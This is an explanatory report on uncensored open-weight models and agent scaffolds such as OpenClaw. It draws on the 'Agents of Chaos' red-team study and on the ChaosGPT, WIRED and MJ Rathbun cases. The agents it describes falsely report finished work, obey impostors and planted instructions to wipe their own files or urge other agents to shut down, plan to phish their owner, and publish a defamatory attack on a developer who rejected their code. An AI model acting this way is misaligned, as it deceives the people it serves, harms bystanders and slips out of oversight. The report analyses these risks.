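Uploaders describe their models as meant for adult fiction much more often than for crime. Of the 11,598 models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, uploaders advertised 3,446 for adult role-play, 2,369 for adult storytelling and 413 for offensive cybersecurity. A model can count in several groups, and its description doesn't prove how anyone uses it. Still, commercial chatbots often decline to write sexual or violent scenes, which gives writers and role-players a reason to use unrestricted models.

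Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the one-command tool, gives political reasons for doing so. In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story by the US broadcaster NPR, Weidmann objects that a few large companies decide what is acceptable, and calls the result "a stifling intellectual climate". Weidmann also argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power for good, and is therefore working to keep the tool available even if sites such as Hugging Face remove abliterated models.

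Weidmann says most demand for such models comes from legitimate research, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. No usage figures support this, but the research need is real. In July 2026, when Hugging Face was investigating the break-in by AI agents, commercial models refused to help analyse the attack, so its staff turned to an open-weight model, as SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reported. The report does not describe that model as modified, which suggests that some defenders can get the help they need without an uncensored one.

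Other legitimate users include police forces, which may use a modified model to simulate terrorist attacks. Evidence of harmful use is mostly anecdotal. WYSU mentions a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. It also mentions a forum user who wanted to make scam calls and was recommended Weidmann's tool.

Critics accept that some users have good reasons for wanting unrestricted models. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that the models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities, and that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but objects to distributing the finished models to everyone. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the potential benefits do not outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release. Andrew Arditi,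 whose research led to abliteration, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn", and would like a middle way that lets people customize models without removing nearly every restriction.

None of the builders quoted in these reports mentions wanting an agent that acts by itself. Weidmann describes an abliterated model as "an answering machine". These quotes are weak evidence about everyone else, since a person who wanted to release a destructive agent would have little reason to tell a journalist.

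### How many are agents

10a Labs have no category for agents, so their study cannot show how many of the 1,643 applications act over time. More than half are chatbots or document programs, which normally stop after answering or finishing a task. Agents are more likely among the 257 cybersecurity tools, but that category could include programs that only suggest attacks to a user as well as programs that carry out attacks for days.

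A hobbyist's agent might not appear in the count, because someone who connects an uncensored model to a general-purpose scaffold such as OpenClaw doesn't need a special application or need to publish anything. Also, the persistence that 10a Labs describe is that of the model files, which can stay available for years even if the model never runs for more than a few minutes at a time.

Download figures are no better as a measure. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* recorded 43.1 million downloads for 8,608 modified models, 60.6% of them from five accounts. Hugging Face does not publish downloads per user, and a person who runs a model on rented computers may download it again each time. Conversely, one download can supply any number of agents.

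The total also depends heavily on what counts as uncensored. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* gives an average of 15,461 downloads for each of its 11,598 models, or about 179 million in total. That figure is high partly because it includes models that never had safety training. One of those, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had about 20 million downloads.

Few companies host uncensored models, so few could count the requests for them. In October 2025 *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one uncensored model among 529 models on OpenRouter, a large service that gives developers access to models from many providers. Most people who want an uncensored model have to run it themselves.

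*Silent Brothers*, a joint project by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, comes closest to a count of running systems. Over 293 days, it found 175,108 computers running Ollama that were open to the internet. Of these, 48% advertised that their models could use tools. Someone could run an agent on those computers, but the study doesn't show whether anyone did.

At least 201 of the computers, or about 0.1%, used standard prompts that told the model to ignore its safeguards. The researchers could see only some prompts, so the real number is probably higher. The models themselves may have been unmodified. SentinelLABS also identified about 5,000 computers that were highly capable and online 87% of the time on average. These computers could run an agent for long periods, but they could also run a chatbot that is idle until its owner uses it.

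By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so the scan missed everyone who kept that setting, presumably including most hobbyists. None of these studies measures how many people have connected an uncensored model to a scaffold, how many of them leave it running unattended, or what goals they give it. The published figures are consistent with anywhere from dozens to tens of thousands of unrestricted agents now running.

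## How a scaffold turns a model into an agent

An uncensored model on a home computer does nothing until a program sends it text. In an agent, that program is the scaffold. It controls what text the model receives, which actions happen and when the model runs again, so how persistent an agent is depends on the scaffold as well as the model.

### One turn of the cycle

Suppose someone sets up an agent to email them a list of free concerts in their town every Friday. All of its work goes through the same cycle:

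1. The scaffold assembles a prompt that contains the goal, saved notes, descriptions of the available tools and the results of recent actions.
2. The model returns text that proposes an action, such as opening a concert hall's website.
3. The scaffold recognizes the proposal by its format and carries it out.
4. The scaffold adds the result, in this case the text of the web page, to its record of the session.
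5. The scaffold sends the longer record back to the model, which proposes the next action.

The model's parameters don't change during this process, so the model itself retains nothing between cycles. If the scaffold leaves the goal out of the prompt, the model has no other record of it.

The third step can fail without anyone noticing. OpenClaw's *Local models*, the project's guide to running models at home, warns that some models write their proposals in the wrong format. OpenClaw then treats the proposal as ordinary text and only logs a warning, so the agent can describe its next action in detail without ever taking it.

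### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

Two hobbyist programs made this design popular in the spring of 2023. A developer called Significant Gravitas posted Auto-GPT on GitHub on March 30, according to Digital Trends' *What is Auto-GPT?* It used OpenAI's GPT-4 and normally waited for the user to authorize its actions, but a continuous mode removed that step. Auto-GPT's *Usage* documentation advised against this mode and warned that the program might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize".

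Auto-GPT also had an optional self-feedback mode, an early attempt to keep an agent on task, in which the model checked whether its actions fitted its current goals. This mode cost more to run. The user also had to request the check during each cycle, so it was little help to an agent running alone.

Yohei Nakajima, a partner at a venture capital firm, created BabyAGI. Nakajima had seen people ask ChatGPT to act as a start-up's co-founder and wanted GPT-4 to run a company by itself. Fortune (2023) reports that Nakajima only later realized the system would work better as an agent for completing tasks.

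The published version had 105 lines of code. The user supplied an objective and a first task. The program asked the model to do the task, saved the answer in a database, asked the model for new tasks based on that answer, and had the model rank the task list by priority. It then repeated these steps with the next task.

BabyAGI included the objective in its prompts, so the model always had access to it, but the new tasks could still stray from it. It also had no end point, because every completed task could lead to more. Both programs could therefore run indefinitely in 2023. That met only one of the five conditions for a persistent optimizer, continuing without prompting, and a program can meet that condition without making any progress.

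### What OpenClaw added

OpenClaw keeps the basic cycle but is designed to run for months as a personal assistant. It adds a heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default. The standard wake-up prompt in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026) told the agent to read a short checklist and "consider outstanding tasks". If the agent replies that nothing needs attention, the scaffold hides the reply from the user. OpenClaw can also start a job at an exact time, in a separate session if the user wants.

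The agent stores its memory mainly in plain text files. It writes daily notes about what happened and keeps a shorter file of things worth remembering for longer. The standard instructions in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* tell the agent "You wake up fresh each session" and warn that anything it doesn't write down will be lost after a restart.

*OpenClaw and Ollama in Agentic AI* (2026) shows how completely the agent's continuity depends on stored files. Its experiment on two open-weight models compared OpenClaw with and without lasting memory. Both versions started each task in a new chat, but the researchers deleted the session records, a small database and the text notes between tasks only in the version without memory.

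According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, the persona file sets out the agent's personality, values and communication style. Both the user and the agent can edit it. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, which comes with the program, includes the line "This file is yours to evolve" and a request that the agent inform the user of any change. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked the developer Scott Shambaugh, had a persona file of this kind.

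By default, OpenClaw can access all the files, passwords and services on the personal computer where it runs. Its standard instructions tell the agent to ask before it runs destructive commands, sends emails or posts in public. These rules are text in editable files, so a builder can delete them. The standard instructions also make the agent a fairly modest assistant that checks the calendar a few times a day and stays quiet at night. A builder who wants a more relentless agent has to rewrite those instructions too.

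### Successors and local models

OpenClaw now has several competitors. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compares seven scaffolds of this type on programming tasks, using the same computer, time limit and prompt for each. The computer had no graphics card, because the models ran on other companies' servers. The scaffold therefore needs only ordinary hardware, and the model is the expensive part of a home-built agent.

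The most widely used successor is probably Hermes Agent, which the New York company Nous Research launched in February 2026. According to *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*, it can write instructions for new skills and improve them with experience. Nous Research's documentation says the set-up program detects an existing OpenClaw installation and offers to import its persona file and memories. Users can therefore move an agent's goal and history to a different scaffold, much as they can move them to a different model.

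Usage figures come mainly from OpenRouter, which counts tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. OpenRouter's *Hermes Agent* page listed a total of 57.1 trillion tokens in late November 2026, and its OpenClaw page listed 10.5 trillion in early December. Some users complain that Hermes needs more tokens for its work, so these totals don't show how many agents of each kind are running.

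Cheaper models account for much of this use. The most used model among OpenClaw's customers on OpenRouter was Step 5 Preview, from the Chinese company StepFun, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna ranked tenth. The list includes the open-weight GLM-5.3, but those requests still ran on a provider's servers, and a hosted agent also stops when nobody pays for its tokens.

Nobody seems to know how many agents run on local models. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* points out that OpenRouter's data excludes models people run on their own machines. OpenClaw can collect statistics on which model providers its users have set up, but this is off by default, and the quick installation has no prompt about it.

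Cost probably limits how many agents run on local models. OpenClaw's guide recommends hardware worth about $30,000 or more for running an agent comfortably on a local model, and lists a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory as suitable only for lighter prompts, at slower speeds. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent*, however, recommends a model with 27 billion parameters for such a card, and models with 9 or 12 billion for cards with less memory. NVIDIA sells the cards, so it has a reason to present modest hardware as sufficient. The two guides may also reflect different standards, since a model can run on a card and still be a poor agent.

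For models that struggle, OpenClaw offers a reduced mode without the standard tools for browsing, scheduling and messaging. This shortens the prompt and makes the agent less likely to fail, but it removes much of what the agent would need to pursue a goal by itself. The guide also recommends keeping a hosted model as a backup. Someone building an unrestricted agent might not want one, because the hosted model could refuse the goal or its provider could notice what the agent was doing.

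Local models avoid the filters that providers apply. In *Agents of Chaos*, the OpenClaw study, one agent used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 through the servers of its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. Its answers about Hong Kong politics and AI censorship repeatedly broke off with an "unknown error", which the researchers attribute to the provider. A local copy would avoid these interruptions but keep any censorship trained into the model.

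Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* describes a hosted open model as the quickest way for ordinary users to get a capable agent, and a local model as the option that offers privacy, full control and no bill from a provider. Hobbyists who want an unrestricted agent have more reason than most to accept a local model's weaker performance.

### One goal across three sessions

The agent with the concert list can lose its goal in several ways. The example is invented, but each fault either could arise from how OpenClaw works or resembles something that happened in *Agents of Chaos*.

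Suppose an owner asks an agent in a chat on Monday to send a list of free concerts every Friday. The agent finds a few concerts and promises to continue on Friday. If it doesn't write the request down, the goal is lost when the session ends, unless the agent later searches the old transcript. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Mira announced that it had learned to refuse certain requests, but the researchers could not find the new rule in its memory files. The agent might also save a shortened version that omits the word "free", such as "send concert list on Fridays", and treat that as the original goal in later sessions.

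By Wednesday a new session has begun, and the heartbeat wakes the agent. If the concert list is not on its checklist, the agent may reply that nothing needs attention, and the owner never sees this reply. Even a correctly saved goal can be missing from the prompt, because OpenClaw cuts long files short when it inserts them. The agent can open the full file, but it needs a reason to.

The agent also reads web pages and messages by other people. If it reads a promoter's request to feature certain bands and copies it into its notes, it may treat the request as part of its job in the next session. Its goal would then have changed without the owner or the agent deciding to change it.

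On Friday a scheduled job starts the agent in a separate session. It compiles the list, but the email fails to send. If the agent records the email as sent anyway, the next session has no obvious reason to try again. OpenClaw's standard instructions also call for the agent to update its long-term memory every few days by adding useful notes and removing outdated entries. The agent could mistake the weekly request for a one-time job and delete it as finished.

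A builder can reduce some of these risks by writing the goal into the persona file from the start. The agent then rereads the original wording every session, which can correct a mistake from the day before, but its goal may still drift during a long run.

Storing a goal in files can also keep an agent pursuing it for too long. If the owner forgets about the agent, the scheduled job will still start every Friday.

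### Six agents in a live test

*Agents of Chaos* is the most detailed account of OpenClaw agents running for more than a few hours. In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents fail. Four of the agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6, all with their refusals intact. Each ran day and night on its own virtual machine, with an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The study describes eleven cases, mostly failures, and five more in which the agents largely resisted or the experiment didn't go as planned.

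Several agents reported success when they had failed. One researcher told an agent called Ash a secret by email and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it eventually reset its mail program, with the researcher's approval, and said the secret was gone. The message was still on the mail provider's server, and Ash's owner had to reinstall the program. In another case, Ash kept responding even though it said more than a dozen times that it was done.

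False reports are a particular problem for agents that rely on notes. A chatbot's false statement misleads whoever reads it, but an agent can save its own false statement and base later actions on it.

Other agents used resources without limit. A researcher asked Ash to monitor a file in a way that would change the file with each check. Ash started two background programs with no end condition, reported that the setup was complete and moved on. Two other agents agreed to remember all their conversations with a researcher and kept adding to a file about her. She then sent ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, which disabled the mail server.

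The researchers also told two agents to answer each other's messages. The agents continued for about an hour, designed a protocol nobody had requested for coordinating their work, and then stopped on their own. The idea came from an earlier incident in which two agents seemed stuck in an endless conversation and their owner panicked and shut one down. A person had in fact been prompting them every few messages. Observers can evidently think an agent is acting alone when someone keeps prompting it.

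None of these processes made the agents persistent optimizers. The background programs would have run until someone stopped them, but they only repeated a simple check and did not adapt. The two agents in conversation developed a new aim, but it replaced their original instructions and lasted no more than an hour.

The agents also carried out most requests that didn't look obviously harmful, even from people with no connection to their owners. One researcher claimed to be short of time and persuaded Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails and the full text of nine. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number in an email, but disclosed it when someone asked for the whole email.

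Two cases involved the files that hold an agent's goals. In the first, a researcher changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. Ash noticed the deception in their existing channel because the account's ID number had not changed. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the false identity. It followed the impostor's instructions to delete its memory, persona and tool files and to accept a new name and a new administrator.

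In the second, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to save a link to it in its memory. The document was on an outside website, where the researcher could edit it at any time. He added special days when Ash should behave in certain ways, including one when it should try to get other agents to shut down. Ash refused about half the time but eventually complied in every case after he reworded the instructions. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked.

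These results suggest that an unrestricted agent in contact with the public could lose its goal in a single conversation. But the outcomes varied widely. Ash refused when a researcher pressed it to delete its whole memory file as an apology, yet it deleted that file and others for someone it took to be its owner. In another test, an agent rejected more than 14 attempts to pass off hostile instructions as official commands.

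The most relevant finding for persistence is that the agents very rarely worked through a plan without help, although heartbeats and scheduled jobs allowed them to. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. Getting an agent to check email and reply where appropriate took several days, because it kept answering messages it had already answered. Part of the trouble was that scheduled jobs often failed to run until an OpenClaw update on February 10.

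The researchers didn't use OpenClaw as its developers intend. Its security advice is that an agent should serve one trusted user and that strangers should not be able to message it directly. The researchers let many people talk to the agents, removed restrictions on tools and allowed the agents to change any of their own instructions. They acknowledge this and call the result "homebrewed". They also looked for individual failures and did not measure how often failures occur, so readers can infer little from the study about the risk to someone who follows the advice.

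The objection matters less for unrestricted agents, whose builders also ignore such advice. It applies mostly to the cases in which agents obeyed strangers, and it doesn't explain why the agents waited for instructions from their own owners. The age of the models is a better reason for caution, because Claude Opus had reached version 5.5 by November 2026. Newer models may need much less help to use the same timers and files, so the agents' passivity is probably the finding most likely to be out of date.

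## Agents given destructive goals or combative personas

The owners of the agents in *Agents of Chaos* gave them no hostile aims, and the agents mostly waited for instructions. Three public cases involve riskier setups. In April 2023, ChaosGPT had the goal of destroying humanity. In February 2026, a journalist gave an ordinary errand to an agent whose model no longer refused requests. That same month, an agent called MJ Rathbun, whose persona file included an instruction not to stand down, attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code. Only the journalist's agent is known to have run on a modified open-weight model, so the other two cases are mainly evidence about goals and persona files.

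### ChaosGPT

On April 5, 2023, a YouTube channel posted a video of a modified Auto-GPT trying to destroy humanity. The video drew more than 119,000 views in a week, according to Know Your Meme. Fox News reported that the builder gave the program five goals: destroy humanity, dominate the world, spread chaos, control people through manipulation and become immortal. The builder also gave it the persona of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", The Decoder reported in *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. The program ran in continuous mode, so nobody had to approve its steps.

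The video lasts about 25 minutes. Futurism describes an agent that could browse the web, read and write files, run code and exchange messages with other agents, printing its reasoning as it went. It first planned to search Google for the most destructive weapons, write an article about the results and work out how to include the weapons in its long-term plans. The search led it to the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961.

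The agent then moved to social media. According to The Decoder, it reasoned that it would need more power before it could have such a bomb, and that manipulating people was the best way to get power. It planned to do this within the law. None of its five goals mentioned the law, so this caution probably came from the training of the commercial model it ran on.

ChaosGPT then tried to delegate some of its research to a second agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The second agent's reply was that it was focused on peace. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), ChaosGPT generated a plan to deceive it into ignoring its programming, and when that failed, went back to searching by itself. Auto-GPT could start helper agents, and this one was another session with a commercial model, not an outsider as press reports of "recruitment" implied.

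At the time of Vice's article, the agent had posted two tweets to an account with 19 followers. In one, it called humans among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence and promised to eliminate them. In the other, it asked what would happen if it got hold of a Tsar Bomba. By the end of the video, the agent had only searched and posted.

Some of the coverage claimed more than the video showed. Futurism wrote that ChaosGPT attempted "to source nukes", but the reported searches were for information about weapons, not for ways to obtain them. Vice inferred that ChaosGPT believed nuclear war was the easiest route to human extinction, but a search for the largest bomb is weak evidence for that. Fox News credited Auto-GPT to OpenAI, although an independent developer had published it.

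Press reports also disagree about which model the program used. The Decoder names GPT-3.5, while Fox News connects the program with GPT-4. The video's description mentions only OpenAI's official API. The confusion may have arisen because Auto-GPT was known for using GPT-4 while the helper agent ran on GPT-3.5. Either way, OpenAI hosted the model and could have cut off the agent's access.

ChaosGPT continued without prompting because the program was set to do so. When the helper refused a task, ChaosGPT first tried a trick and then did the work itself, so it had some ability to adapt. Its stated goals stayed the same while its methods changed from weapons research to tweeting. But Auto-GPT kept supplying those goals as text, and a run of this length cannot show whether the agent would have held to them over many sessions. By the definitions used here, it was an active agent with destructive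 assigned goals, but it made no measurable progress towards any of the five.

GPT-4chan had nearly the opposite design to ChaosGPT. In 2022, Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned an open-weight model on posts from 4chan's notoriously abusive politics board. Bots using the model then posted thousands of messages there. The model's hostility came from this fine-tuning, and nobody had given it a goal beyond producing the next post. The bots reached far more people than ChaosGPT's first tweets did, but each reply depended on the thread it was answering, and the replies were not steps towards a larger goal.

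### The WIRED test

Will Knight, who writes about AI for WIRED, used OpenClaw as a personal assistant and called the agent Molty. Its work was uneven. Spiers writes in *Revenge of the Angry Bot* that it tried to have several single servings of guacamole delivered to Knight's house.

Knight also wanted the agent to negotiate with a phone company, so he switched it to a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with its guardrails removed. He reported in WIRED in February 2026 that the agent instead planned to phish him with deceptive messages. According to Spiers, it aimed to get him to give up his phone. Knight stopped the agent at once.

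Nobody had given this agent a destructive goal, so the result seems to conflict with the view that removing refusals only widens what a model will accept. The view could still be right, because a model chooses methods as well as accepting goals, and an ordinary model may discard a deceptive plan that a modified one will propose. In that case, the edit changed which methods the agent would consider without giving it a new wish to harm anyone. The model may instead have confused the people involved and treated its owner as the person it had to persuade. One run cannot settle the question, which would take repeated runs of the ordinary and modified models on the same errand.

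This confusion matters for persistence, because tricking Knight out of his phone would not have won him anything from the phone company. If the agent changed its method, the new one no longer served the goal. Knight intervened before the agent could meet an obstacle or start a second session, so the other four conditions remain untested.

It is also unknown whether the plan would have worked. Without its refusals, gpt-oss-120b did well on AgentHarm, so it could probably have sent some convincing messages. Knight had removed only the refusals and kept the other limits. His own supervision was enough to end the episode, and it helped that he was both the owner and the target.

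### MJ Rathbun and the rejected code

The builder of MJ Rathbun, who remains anonymous, said in a statement published after the agent became notorious that they had wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. According to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts by Shambaugh, the agent's target, the builder ran OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine and gave the agent its own accounts. They switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. A builder can evidently weaken model developers' supervision without running a model on their own hardware.

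The builder did not name the models, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) lists the model as unknown. The models were presumably ordinary hosted ones whose refusal behavior had not been removed.

The agent's assignment was to find bugs in scientific programs, fix them and submit the fixes. The builder told it to set timed reminders for almost everything, including checking for replies on GitHub, and to blog about its work so that the builder could follow it without receiving messages. Unlike the owners in *Agents of Chaos*, this builder discouraged the agent from asking what to do, and when it reported a comment on its code, usually wrote back something like "you respond, dont ask me".

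The persona file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not let humans or other AIs intimidate it when it was right. It also prohibited being "an asshole" and leaking private information. Shambaugh found the file remarkable mainly because it was ordinary. It used no elaborate jailbreak tricks and never instructed the agent to be malicious.

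In February 2026 the agent submitted a change to Matplotlib that replaced one function with a faster equivalent. The agent reported a 36% gain in speed in its own log, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). Shambaugh closed the request because the project requires a human to take part in any new code and to understand it. The maintainers had also reserved this task to help new programmers learn. They later decided that the improvement was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth merging anyway.

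According to Rathbun's log, the agent then searched Shambaugh's GitHub history and found more than half a dozen accepted performance improvements. It presented one of them, with a speed-up of only 25%, as evidence of hypocrisy. Under the heading "Counterattack", the log lists a "scathing" blog post and a comment on the closed request that linked to the post. In the post, which was about 1,100 words long, the agent claimed that Shambaugh felt threatened by AI and wanted to protect "his little fiefdom". It also presented invented details as fact.

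The log also records smaller obstacles. The computer could not find the GitHub program, so the agent ran it using its full path. The agent's first comment linked to the wrong address for the attack, so it deleted the comment and posted a corrected one. It then planned to watch for Shambaugh's response, consider appealing to the other maintainers, keep contributing code and collect incidents to build a case for "AI contributor rights". *Agents of Chaos* found that an agent's account of its own work can be false, but here the code request, the attack and the comment were all public.

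The agent later apologized in the GitHub discussion and in a new post, but kept submitting code to other projects. The builder says they learned of the attack only afterwards. They told the agent "you should act more professional" and left it running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked the builder to shut it down, and its GitHub account then became inactive.

The extent of the harm is debatable, but it seems to have been real and modest, and news coverage accounted for some of it. About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, generally where people had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the case with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up, and later retracted it. Shambaugh at first called the agent's post defamatory, but the following month he told Weiss (2026), in *The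 STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that it was not libelous and had not bothered him personally. He worried more about readers who might believe it and about future targets with less technical knowledge.

### Who decided on the attack

A spreadsheet of the agent's activity on GitHub, which a reader helped Shambaugh to compile, shows it working at regular intervals for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours into this stretch and the apology before the end of it. Using this record and the builder's statement, Shambaugh gives these odds:

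| Explanation | Odds |
|---|---|
| The agent acted without the builder instructing or approving the attack | 75% |
| The builder directed or approved the attack | 20% |
| A person wrote it while posing as an AI, or prompted a chatbot by hand | 5% |

The low figure for a human impostor looks about right, because the agent researched and published two posts of around 1,000 words one after the other, faster than a person could have written them. But Shambaugh cites an early estimate that people posing as bots accounted for 54% of activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

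Choosing between the other two explanations is harder. The 59-hour record shows that nobody steered the agent the whole time. But the attack took only an hour or two, and Shambaugh accepted in the interview with Weiss that someone could have steered the agent part of the time. The speed and long hours are good evidence that software did the writing, but they do not show where the idea came from.

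Shambaugh relies mostly on behaviour and motive for this. The builder denies ordering or reading the attack. The agent attacked nobody else and apologized, which would be odd if someone behind it wanted to cause trouble. The attack also stayed online after the apology, as if no one was looking after the site. The agent wrote that it received corrective guidance only after the incident, but the same comment gave a confused account of who had deployed it. Shambaugh advises against putting much weight on the comment.

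However, the builder is anonymous, and nobody can check the statement. They could have messaged the agent at any point, and they may have wanted attention. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes their apology, which began with "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you". Someone also launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading, although Shambaugh suspects opportunists with no connection to the agent.

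Much of this evidence fits both explanations, because a builder who typed one short instruction and then lost interest would leave almost the same public record as one who typed nothing. The 75% is a well-informed personal judgment, and a sceptic could move much of it to the second row without contradicting any known fact.

There is also some doubt about who wrote the persona file. The agent could edit it, and the builder says they don't know when the lines about not standing down and championing free speech appeared. Some lines have spelling mistakes that point to a human author, such as "Your a scientific programming God!", while others read like AI text. Shambaugh thinks the builder wrote several lines, the agent added or changed others, and the builder only loosely monitored the result, which would mean nobody fully designed the combative persona.

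### MJ Rathbun and the five conditions

Of the three agents, MJ Rathbun comes closest to a persistent optimizer. Its timers kept it working for days, and the builder says their messages to it were five to ten words long. It got past its technical problems by itself, and after the quarrel it kept to its general assignment by continuing to submit code.

Some of this persistence needed little initiative. When Shambaugh plotted the agent's activity by time of day, the pattern seemed to follow the habits of people in the United States, because much of the activity was a response to others. Answering notifications is easier than deciding what to do when nobody has written, although the agent also had instructions to look for new projects.

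The attack is the hardest part to classify. Shambaugh interprets it as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code, which would make it a new way for the agent to pursue its original goal. The log partly supports this reading, since it contains a suggestion to appeal to the other maintainers. But the agent also campaigned for the rights of AI contributors, a goal its builder had not assigned. It seems to have pursued both goals briefly and then backed away from the quarrel. That looks more like a reaction to an insult, of the kind common in its training data, than a strategy.

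There is also no good evidence of progress. The Matplotlib request failed, and Shambaugh's posts give no count of the changes that other projects accepted. It is therefore unclear whether an agent that submits code for 59 hours helps projects or makes extra work for human volunteers.

| Condition | ChaosGPT | Knight's agent | MJ Rathbun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its goal between sessions | Untested | Untested | Largely |
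| Recovers from obstacles | Weakly | Untested | Yes, from technical ones |
| Changes means but not end | On paper | Apparently not | Unclear |
| Continues without prompting | Yes, in a short video | Untested | Yes, apart from brief messages |
| Makes measurable progress | No | None before it was stopped | Not shown |

### Later tests of destructive goals

ChaosGPT has no well-known successor that combines the same goal with a newer model and real tools. Later researchers have tested what models write when given such a goal, which is safer and much easier to score. *Can LLMs Threaten Human Survival?* (2025) gave a model the beginning of a passage and let it write the rest. One set of instructions told the model it was a malevolent AI with unlimited power and the goal of destroying humanity. Another told it to be loyal to humans.

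The opening of one published example describes an AI that manages the world's energy network and resents people for tampering with its algorithms. In the continuation, the AI breaks into military systems, causes a nuclear panic, falsifies medical data, ruins harvests and finally sends robots to kill the survivors. This is far more elaborate than anything ChaosGPT planned, but each step assumes access that no such model has, and the opening leads naturally to a story of revenge. A completion like this shows that a model will write about catastrophe, but writing it doesn't involve choosing a first action, seeing it fail and trying another.

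Shrivu Shankar's break-in experiment had a much smaller goal, but it is closer to a real test because his agents had working tools. Unlike ChaosGPT, they also had a definite target and could tell whether a login had worked.

### Why the mundane goal did more harm

ChaosGPT and MJ Rathbun differed in too many other ways for a comparison to show that destructive goals are harmless and ordinary ones dangerous. Almost three years separate them, and models improved greatly in between. At the rate of doubling given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best agents could handle tasks nearly 30 times as long by February 2026 as in April 2023. MJ Rathbun may not have used the best models, but it wrote working code, gathered material about a stranger and corrected its own errors. Nothing in the accounts of ChaosGPT suggests that it could have done all that.

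Better models explain only part of the difference. A model from 2023 could have written a blog post attacking someone, and ChaosGPT could already publish text online, but it directed its insults at humanity as a whole rather than at an individual.

The size of the goal probably matters. An agent on a home computer cannot complete any meaningful part of "destroy humanity", and it cannot tell from hour to hour whether it is getting closer. ChaosGPT did what it could instead, which was search and post. Fixing a bug, by contrast, is a small job with a clear result, and somebody has to accept or reject the work. MJ Rathbun's assignment therefore brought it into contact with strangers, one of whom rejected its work. The harm came from that contact combined with instructions in its persona file to push back.

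The comparison is also somewhat unfair, since it measures ChaosGPT against human extinction and MJ Rathbun against harm to one person's reputation. If ChaosGPT had named an individual in its tweets, it might have caused similar harm on a smaller scale.

Chance also played a part. Shambaugh estimated that this kind of free software was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, and he knew of no earlier attack like the one on him. Many other agents must have had code rejected without anyone hearing about it. Even MJ Rathbun, with the same persona file or a similar one, is known to have attacked only one person, though the builder's advice to act more professionally may have helped. ChaosGPT is famous for a single video, and a hundred runs might have included one in which it harassed somebody.

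No published experiment varies the goal while holding the model, tools and persona file fixed, so how much each cause contributed is a matter of judgment. Better models and an achievable goal seem to have mattered most, and chance seems to have decided who the target was. If that is right, a builder who wanted to do damage would do more harm with a narrow hostile goal than with a grand one. An agent like MJ Rathbun can harass a named person, and Shambaugh expects deliberate users of the next generation of this technology to be the greater problem.

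## How long an agent holds to its goal

A long job gives an agent many chances to go wrong. If a job takes n steps and each succeeds with probability p, the job succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step job 37% of the time and a 1,000-step job about once in 23,000 attempts. An agent that gets 99.9% right completes the 100-step job 90% of the time and the 1,000-step job 37% of the time.

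Correcting mistakes can help an agent as much as making fewer of them. If an agent that gets 99% of steps right notices and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in 1,000 stays wrong, the same as for an agent that is right 99.9% of the time. Checking takes extra steps and can introduce new errors, but an agent that does it well can last much longer than its raw accuracy suggests.

The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that a single unrepaired error ruins the job, and that errors are independent. Endless goals often don't fit the second assumption. An agent trying to gain followers loses only one post if that post fails. Errors also stop being independent once an agent writes a mistake into its notes.

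Test results also suggest that failures are not independent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports OpenAI's GPT-5 results on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 passed about a third of these tasks on every run and failed another third on every run. METR runs each task six times, so a model with an even chance of passing each run would pass all six on only about one task in 64. GPT-5's failures evidently depended heavily on the task. An agent that can't do some step gains little from trying again, while one that can do every step of its job may run far longer than the formula predicts.

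### Time horizons

METR bases its time horizons on more than 100 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to do most of these tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts how often a model succeeds at tasks of each length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

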